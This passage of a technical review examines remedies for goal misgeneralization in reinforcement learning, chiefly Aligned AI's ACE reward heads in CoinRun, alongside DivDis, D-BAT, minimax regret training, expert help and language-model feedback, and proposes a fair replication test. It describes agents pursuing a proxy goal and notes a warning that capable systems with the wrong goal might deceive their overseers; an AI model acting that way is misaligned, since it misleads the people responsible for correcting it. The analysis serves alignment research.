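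Suppose that the coin rate of each kind of agent varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$. The 12.57-point gain would equal two of these standard deviations if $s$ were about 4.4 points, and the prudent agent's 6.29-point gain would do so if $s$ were about 2.2 points. The actual value of $s$ is unknown without repeated runs, but variation between runs could more easily explain the prudent agent's gain than the larger one.

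### Extra practice and an unknown maximum

Besides their reward, the ACE agents had the advantage of training in levels with displaced coins, which the standard agent met only in the test. A standard agent that reaches an end wall with no coin is in a new situation, because in training the level always ended there. Practice in the new levels could teach an agent to get unstuck from such places, and an agent that wanders around for longer could run into more coins.

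One check would be to train another agent in the same levels for 100,000 steps, but on the "right end" hypothesis. If its coin rate stayed near 59%, extra practice would not explain the gain. So little extra training is unlikely to improve general skill much, though a specific habit, such as turning round at a bare wall, might take much less practice than learning to play.

Armstrong and colleagues also don't show how well an agent could do if it trained on the true reward in the new levels, so a coin rate of 71.70% is hard to judge. If such an agent reached 75%, ACE would have achieved about 79% of the possible improvement over the standard agent. If it reached 95%, the figure would be about 35%. A small gap between ACE and that agent would suggest that ACE misses coins because the levels are hard for any agent of this kind, while a large gap would suggest a poor reward head or too little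 training.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such an agent for a different purpose in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They gave it the true reward in CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, so that it could act as an expert that a standard agent could ask for help. A policy that learned when to follow the expert and when to follow the standard agent did much better than the expert alone. An agent trained on the true reward would therefore be a useful reference point for ACE, but its score shouldn't be treated as the best possible.

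The coin rate also doesn't show why the agent missed coins. The agent trained on the chosen hypothesis missed 28.30% of them, and it matters a great deal whether it usually died on the way to them or ran past them to the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used proxy scores and separate tests in non-distinguishing levels to rule out poor play as the main cause of low scores, but Armstrong and colleagues report no such check.

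### Turning back for the coin

The videos that accompanied the announcement are better evidence of a changed goal than the coin rates. In a short level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jump over the coin on their way right. The ACE agent then jumps back and takes it, while the standard agent stays at the end of the level, jumping against the wall. Better survival or a lucky route could explain why an agent touches more coins in passing, but not why it turns back to get one. The behaviour fits Armstrong and colleagues' reading that the agent was now pursuing the coin.

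In another, more ambiguous video, the coin lies at an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight to the coin, but the standard agent stays on the left and makes no progress. Armstrong and colleagues describe the standard agent as too "afraid" of the monsters. Their explanation makes sense, because an agent trying to reach the right end has to get past the monsters, whereas one trying to reach the coin does not. But Langosco and colleagues would call it a capability failure when an agent gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. The ACE agent's practice in levels of this kind could also explain the difference.

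Armstrong and colleagues selected the levels shown in both videos, and two levels out of 50,000 can't show how common the behaviour was. They could have counted how often each agent passed a coin and came back for it. A large difference between the agents' counts would support their interpretation much more strongly than the difference in coin rates, since an agent that ignores coins has no reason to turn round.

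Other researchers could not repeat the experiment from the published account because the algorithm was proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues promised that the algorithm and several demonstrations would soon be available for testing. Two years later, while the patent was still pending, Daniels and colleagues published a loss function for ACE, but they applied it to classifiers and to detecting tampered measurements, not to CoinRun.

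### The claim and the publicity

Armstrong and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "solveable", though they qualify this at the end of their paper. In the announcement, they called it only plausible that methods from small problems would extend to more dangerous environments. Their claim is reasonable in the sense that the agent learned to go back for the coin after a person answered one question, even though the labelled data gave no reason to prefer the coin. But the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins, so it has not solved CoinRun in the ordinary sense of the word.

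Aligned AI was less careful in its press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, which describes the company as the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. Langosco and colleagues had built the levels to demonstrate a failure and study its causes, and had not set a score to beat. The release also claims that ACE "figures out to go for the coin", without new reward information, "just as a human would", but doesn't mention that a human made the choice.

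Whether that choice counts as reward information depends partly on the definition. The game gave the agents no reward in the new levels, and Armstrong and colleagues disclosed the human choice in their announcement, but the person's answer revealed which goal was intended. The prudent agent's 65.42% is the result obtained without any new information about the goal.

Kahn's (2023) Fortune article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, adds the sensible condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". Kahn reports the coin rates as 59% and 72%, but he too leaves out the human choice and the prudent agent. He says ACE tests which of its hypotheses best accounts for the new data. It cannot do this in CoinRun, because the new levels contain no rewards for the hypotheses to explain. He also describes the baseline agent as "just performing random actions".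 An agent that pressed buttons at random would seldom get far into a level, so readers could easily conclude that the standard agent could barely play.

Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples, and that the company wanted the AI to find the right objective the first time it met unfamiliar data. Better algorithms could reduce the exploration an agent needs to tell the two goals apart, but the agent still couldn't tell from the examples which goal the designer wanted.

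This matters for the article's main illustration, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Kahn writes that the car's software had learned to identify crosswalks instead of people. A car in that situation needs a policy that is safe under both hypotheses, because it has no time to show someone two images and wait for an answer. The prudent agent is therefore the more relevant comparison, and its gain was only half as large.

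The announcement mentions methods for choosing the best reward without human feedback but defers describing them. Daniels and colleagues later described one case where this is possible. In their tampering task, the AI never fakes measurements when the outcome is good, so if the two heads disagree, the intended head must be the one that predicts a bad outcome. CoinRun has no such asymmetry, since an agent can reach the coin without the wall or the wall without the coin. A designer would have to know something else about the goal to choose a reward automatically.

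### How does anyone know what the heads learned?

The announcement includes another example, in which every smiling face in the labelled pictures had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. Armstrong and colleagues report that ACE separated expression from colour, even though colour is much simpler to learn. One reader asked how they knew that the choice was really between expression and colour.

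The person's choice between two images can't show which feature a head responds to. In CoinRun, an image that one head scores highly might show the agent touching a coin while also in mid-jump, above a ledge and far from the wall. The person notices the coin and picks the image, but the head may have responded to the ledge.

The best reply is to change one feature at a time. For example, an experimenter could replace the red bar on a smiling face with a blue one, which should change the prediction of a head that uses the bar but not of one that uses the expression. The equivalent test in CoinRun is to remove the coin from a high-scoring pair of frames and change nothing else. If the predicted reward hardly changes, the head has not learned to respond to the coin. The experimenter should also try frames in which the agent lands on a ledge just beside a coin, because a head that has learned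 "coin nearby" would also pass the removal test.

The agent's behaviour also makes it likely that the chosen head rewarded something closely connected with coins in these levels. An agent trained on a reward for ledges or jumping would have little reason to turn back for a coin, or to collect coins 12.57 points more often. But the connection might not hold in levels with different graphics or new objects, the kind of change that exposed the original proxy.

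### Would a capable agent notice the ambiguity unaided?

Another reader argued that capable AI systems would deal with the problem themselves. To do scientific work, an AI has to recognise when its evidence fits two hypotheses equally well. When such a system first came to a level with the coin away from the right end, it would give roughly equal probabilities to the coin and the right end being the goal. It would then try each one or ask a person, and update its beliefs. The reader thought an agent that couldn't do this also couldn't improve itself, and so would be much less dangerous unless someone gave it control of weapons or it was extraordinarily persuasive.

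Trying each goal would not help in the unlabelled levels, because neither attempt would earn a reward. The remaining option is to ask a person, as the ACE procedure does. The argument also assumes that the agent is uncertain about its goal and wants to find out what it should be, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee. An agent that had learned to pursue the right-hand end of the level could work out that its designers wanted the coin and still have no reason to fetch it. Langosco and colleagues warn that highly capable systems with the wrong goal might even deceive the people in charge of them.

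There is also evidence that a standard CoinRun agent doesn't detect the ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues let such an agent request help from their expert in choosing its next action whenever it was uncertain, and tested it on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. They tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. With each measure, the agent performed better than it did without help. However, it requested help most often at the far right wall, when it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Requesting help at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures, probably because some of the help then arrived earlier in the level.

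To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate policies to decide when to consult the expert. One policy received the raw game image and consulted the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the standard agent's internal representation of the image. It consulted the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the standard agent's representation does not capture the coin. This evidence is indirect, since the representation might contain information about the coin in a form that the policy failed to use.

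If Trinh and colleagues are right, this agent had no internal representation of the coin, so it could not consider whether the coin was its goal. ACE's hypotheses take the game images as input, so they can still learn to detect a coin that the agent's network ignores. But Trinh and colleagues studied a small network trained on a single game. A system capable of scientific work would probably notice the coin, and the reader's argument would then depend on whether the system cared which goal its designers had intended.

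## What has been replicated and how to run a fair test

The CoinRun result for ACE comes from a single experiment by the company that developed the method. Other teams have confirmed the failure that the experiment was meant to correct, and have retested disagreement losses on classifiers. But nobody else appears to have used a selected reward head to train an agent to pursue the coin.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
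|---|---|---|
| Agents trained with the coin at the right end ignore coins placed elsewhere | Repeated by several teams | Langosco and colleagues; Rohin Shah and colleagues; Armstrong and colleagues; Trinh and colleagues |
| Disagreement losses help classifiers when a spurious correlation is complete | Retested for DivDis and D-BAT; depends on the mix rate and the network | Benoit and colleagues; Daniels and colleagues |
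| Training on a selected reward head makes a CoinRun agent pursue the coin | No independent replication known | Armstrong and colleagues |

### How independent the evidence is

Rohin Shah and colleagues provide the strongest confirmation of the CoinRun failure, because they modified the game themselves and used a different training algorithm. Trinh and colleagues used the altered levels that Langosco's team had made, so their result mainly shows that other researchers can reproduce the failure with the original setup. The corner maze failure is also easy to reproduce. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory trained a standard agent in that maze for 75 million steps, rather than the original 200 million, and found the same failure.

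However, coin rates are not comparable between papers. Armstrong and colleagues note that their standard agent's rate of 59.13% is quite different from the figure Langosco's team reported. A member of Langosco's team told them that the two papers used different baselines, but that Armstrong and colleagues' scoring method was reasonable. Anyone repeating the ACE experiment therefore has to train and score a new standard agent instead of using a published number.

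The evidence for ACE is thinner than for DivDis and D-BAT even on classifiers, since people from Aligned AI took part in both ACE papers. The 2025 paper doesn't include a reinforcement learning test. Its closest experiment is the one on tampered measurements, where the heads evaluate records of an agent's behaviour but no agent trains on their output. Cho and colleagues trained agents with a DivDis loss, but they used the loss for exploration.

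A replication could have gone largely unnoticed in a student thesis, code repository or forum post, and failed attempts often go unpublished. The lack of a known replication is a reason for caution about the result, but it is not evidence that the result is wrong.

Lee and colleagues have published their code for DivDis, and D-BAT's code is public. ACE appears to have no public code. Daniels and colleagues promise to release one repository when their paper is accepted, for the models that predict measurements in the tampering task. Their paper gives the loss function, batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights, which is enough to write an implementation.

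That implementation might differ from the one used in CoinRun, because Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as a class of algorithms and the 2023 version was proprietary. If a new implementation failed in CoinRun, that would be evidence against the published loss, but the original 71.70% could still be correct for the version Aligned AI ran.

### Seven agents and one set of frames

A fair test needs several agents that the original experiment lacked. For each random seed, the experimenter would train a standard agent and copy it six times. Each copy would then train with a different reward for another 100,000 steps in the same unlabelled levels.

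| Agent | Reward during the extra steps | What its score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No extra steps | How often a misgeneralizing agent gets the coin |
| Practice control | A head that rewards the right end | How much practice in the new levels helps without a change of goal |
| Plain ensemble | The selected head of two trained only on the labels | Whether ordinary differences between heads are enough |
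| DivDis | The selected DivDis head | Whether statistical independence helps |
| D-BAT | The selected D-BAT head | Whether disagreement on every frame helps |
| ACE | The selected ACE head | Whether disagreement on selected frames helps |
| True reward | The game's own reward for the coin | The best result to expect from this much extra training |

Copying the standard agent gives all the other agents the same initial skills and saves a lot of computing. At Langosco's rate of about 30 GPU hours for 200 million steps, 100,000 steps take less than a minute of GPU time. Most of the computing goes into training the standard agents, plus whatever the heads need.

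The practice control could use the head that a person rejected in the ACE run. The experimenter should first check that head's output against the game's record of the agent's position, to confirm that it rewards reaching the right end. If it doesn't, a short program that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent gets there would work better.

All the heads should learn from the same frames. The original exploration may have reached hardly any displaced coins, so the experimenter should also collect a second set of frames by starting the explorer at random places in each level. If every method failed on the original frames but worked on the second set, the problem would be exploration, not the losses. The game can log each coin touch and each arrival at the wall, so the experimenter can calculate the mix rate afterwards without giving the methods any labels.

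A fair test should also run DivDis and D-BAT at the mix rates that suit them. Someone with access to the game's log could resample the frames to reach those rates. These runs would show what the losses can do with ideal data, but they should be reported separately because they would use information that a real designer doesn't have.

Tuning could easily bias the comparison. In the classifier experiments of Daniels and colleagues, the best weight on the disagreement loss ranged from 1 to 64 for DivDis, from 0.01 to 0.3 for D-BAT and from 1 to 8 for ACE with a bound of 0.1. A weight tuned on one data set may therefore be badly wrong for game frames. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, on spare seeds and levels, with no access to the true reward in unlabelled levels. The experimenter should then fix all settings before starting the final runs.

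D-BAT and ACE also need different metrics for tuning. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT's accuracy on new data was strongly related to its loss on held-out labelled data. For ACE the relation was reversed, so choosing the lowest labelled loss would tend to pick worse heads. Total loss is the better guide for ACE. They also found that raising ACE's bound gradually made a substantial difference when the bound was 0.5 and the mix rate was low, but only a modest one when the bound was 0.1. Because conflicts are rare in CoinRun, the gradual increase is worth keeping.

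Each selection should be made by a person who doesn't know which method produced the heads. They would see one high-scoring image per head and could answer "neither". If they do, the standard agent's score should count as the method's result for that seed. Leaving such runs out would make an unreliable method look better than it is, because only its successes would count.

### How many runs

Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference in coin rate worth detecting and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the coin rate between seeds. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula for the number of runs of each agent is

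$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If both $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are 5 percentage points, this gives 15.7, or about 16 runs. The exact figure is 17 because the experimenter has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. Sixteen standard agents would take about 480 GPU hours, and the extra steps for all their copies would add about an hour and a half.

Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for ACE in CoinRun, but 5 points is a plausible guess. Suppose ACE finds the coin in 80% of runs, its agents score 71.70% in those runs, and they stay at 59.13% in the rest. The standard deviation would be

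$$12.57\times\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}\approx5.0.$$

The number of runs depends heavily on this guess. A spread of 10 points would raise it to 63, and a spread of 2.5 would lower it to about 4. A small pilot wouldn't estimate the spread precisely, because after five runs the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. If the effect is as large as the original 12.57 points, about four runs of each agent should be enough to detect it with a spread of 5.

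Comparing copies of the same standard agent may reduce the number needed. If the scores of two copies have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the formula's result is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it to 8. Counting on this in advance would be risky. Testing three main comparisons instead of one would raise the number to about 21 if the overall risk of a false alarm must stay at 5%.

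The experimenter could save time by testing each agent on 1,000 levels instead of 50,000. This would add a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which would increase a spread of 5 points to only 5.2.

### Results that would confirm or refute the claim

The most important comparison is between ACE and the practice control. With 16 runs of each and a spread of 5 points, the 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the observed difference. A 6-point advantage for ACE would be good evidence of a real effect, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.6. A 3-point advantage would leave the question open. A 1-point advantage would rule out an effect as large as 5 points and refute the claim in any form that matters.

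Better survival alone could raise the coin rate, so a fair test should also check whether the ACE agent collects more of the coins that lie off the usual route and turns back more often for coins it has passed.

If the plain ensemble did as well as ACE, choosing among reward heads would work without the disagreement loss. If DivDis and D-BAT matched ACE, there would be no evidence that it helps to make the heads disagree only on selected frames.

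The agent trained on the true reward is a check on the test. If it did no better than the practice control, 100,000 steps would be too few to change the agent's goal even with a perfect reward, and the experimenter could learn little about the heads from the other scores. The experimenter would have to rerun the test with more training for every copy.

One could call CoinRun solved if ACE comes within 5 points of the agent trained on the true reward. With intervals of this width, the observed gap could be at most about 1.4 points. A method that passes the comparison with the practice control but fails this one would have reduced goal misgeneralization without eliminating it.

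### What the rival remedies need

Even a successful replication wouldn't show that reward heads are the best remedy, because other methods have different requirements. All of them need information about the intended goal that the ambiguous training levels don't provide.

| Remedy | What must be available | Source of information about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward heads | Unlabelled levels in which the candidate goals conflict | A person's choice between heads |
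| Minimax regret training | A way to find or make distinguishing levels and train in them | The true reward in those levels |
| Expert help | An expert on call after deployment | The expert's actions |
| Language-model feedback | New levels in which the model can compare runs | The model's preferences |

### Minimax regret training

Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train for the worst case. An adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, and the agent trains on those levels. If a mouse ignores cheese that is away from the corner, its regret is high in those mazes, so the adversary supplies more of them. The mouse can then improve only by learning to go to the cheese.

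Each kind of training has its own theorem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a true return more than $C$ below the best possible on that level. These levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mix $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment mix $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of its objective.

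The theorem about standard training applies when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. Some policy $\pi$ is then good enough for training to stop at, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C.$$

If distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy can be nearly optimal there and still do badly at the intended goal in deployment. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.8, a policy that falls at most 0.01 short of optimal in training could fall more than 0.72 short in deployment.

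Minimax regret training looks for a policy that minimises

$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $G^R$ is the expected regret under the true reward and $\Lambda$ can be any mix of the available levels. The second theorem is that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

With the numbers above, the loss in deployment is at most 0.01 instead of more than 0.72.

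Because the policy observes which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

The guarantee weakens in realistic conditions. It covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes that the adversary finds the worst mix of them. The bound worsens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. An agent that sees only part of a level can't always avoid regret, so the bound must also allow for the smallest regret the agent could achieve.

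Regret works better than return as the adversary's criterion for choosing levels. Every policy scores zero in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that looks for low returns could keep choosing that maze, and the agent would learn nothing. Regret in that maze is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that goal misgeneralization can persist under training that maximizes worst-case return when the best possible return in some levels is low.

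The experiments tested the idea in three grid games. The standard method, domain randomization, draws new levels from the underlying mix. Robust prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

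Each adversary also needed an estimate of the best possible return. A practical estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. An "oracle" estimator solved the level with a graph algorithm, which is possible only because the games are simple. The team then tested the trained agents on 256 distinguishing levels for 512 steps.

In the corner maze, agents trained with domain randomization learned to pursue the cheese only when about 10% of training levels were distinguishing levels. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods did so at 1%, and some of the methods worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimator avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with the practical estimator was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall, because it can replay a distinguishing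 level only after drawing one by chance.

The practical estimator failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in this game have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 0.9, but the agent has never scored above 0.4 and now averages 0.4. Its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 0.5, so the adversary will discard a level that the agent badly needs to train on.

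When the underlying mix had no distinguishing levels, an adversary that could only replay levels could not find any. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels. An equivalent edit in CoinRun would move the coin away from the wall.

But moving the coin would help only if the game still rewarded the agent for collecting it. Minimax regret training needs a reliable true reward in distinguishing levels, which the CoinRun agents in the ACE experiment lacked. A designer who had that reward and knew the coin's position was the problem could place some coins at random instead of using an adversary. The adversary is worth using when nobody knows what the proxy is or which levels would expose it.

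Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because better systems will be better at finding high-regret levels. This seems right if the reward can be trusted. But if the reward is wrong in unusual levels, a stronger adversary will train the agent more thoroughly on the mistake.

### Asking an expert during deployment

If no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals, neither reward heads nor minimax regret can separate them in advance. The agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in 2024 and were, to their knowledge, the first to study it for goal misgeneralization. Each time the agent asked, an expert agent trained on the true reward supplied one action.

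The agent asked for help too late when it relied on measures of its own uncertainty, so the team also tried to detect unusual scenes. They used Deep-SVDD, which learns to fit data from familiar levels inside the smallest possible sphere. Scenes further from the centre count as more unusual, and the agent asks for help when the distance passes a threshold.

This method worked clearly better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the agent's internal representation, but barely better when applied to the raw image, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. Even the better version only matched an agent that asked at random moments. It spread its requests through the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the sight of a displaced coin.

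The policies that learned when to ask an expert by training in the test levels aren't a practical remedy, because a designer who could train there with the true reward would hardly need an expert.

Asking for help also requires many expert answers. An agent that asks at 10% of time steps needs ten answers in a 100-step level, and it has to keep asking in later levels because it doesn't learn from the expert's actions. The ACE procedure used one human answer in total. Trinh and colleagues did not penalize the agent for asking, but compared methods at equal request rates. They suggest that future agents should ask for longer stretches of help and learn from it.

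In later work, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of requests as a general problem, which they call Learning to Yield and Request Control (YRC). The agent has no contact with experts during training, but at test time it must decide when to act alone and when to hand over control. They released YRC-Bench, an open-source set of test environments with simulated experts and several standard methods for comparison, and proposed a new way to validate strategies before deployment.

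### Feedback from a language model

A language model might replace the human judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory paused an agent's training in the corner maze after two-thirds of its 75 million steps. They described the task to GPT-4 Turbo, showed it 300 recorded runs and asked how the agent might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, its response identified the problem that the cheese could not be told apart from its location. This is encouraging, although they had prompted it to look for this kind of problem.

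Following the model's suggestion, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 runs. GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. It favoured the second run in 56% of pairs, so they gave it each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training.

The new reward improved the agent's test score for seven of the ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, probably because the agent went back to its original mazes for the final stage of training. The reward model had learned to penalise going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the cheese was never elsewhere in those mazes, so the penalty never applied. The ACE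 agent avoided this problem by training on its selected reward in levels where the coin had moved. Nait El Barj and Sautory could have done the same, since they already had the new mazes.
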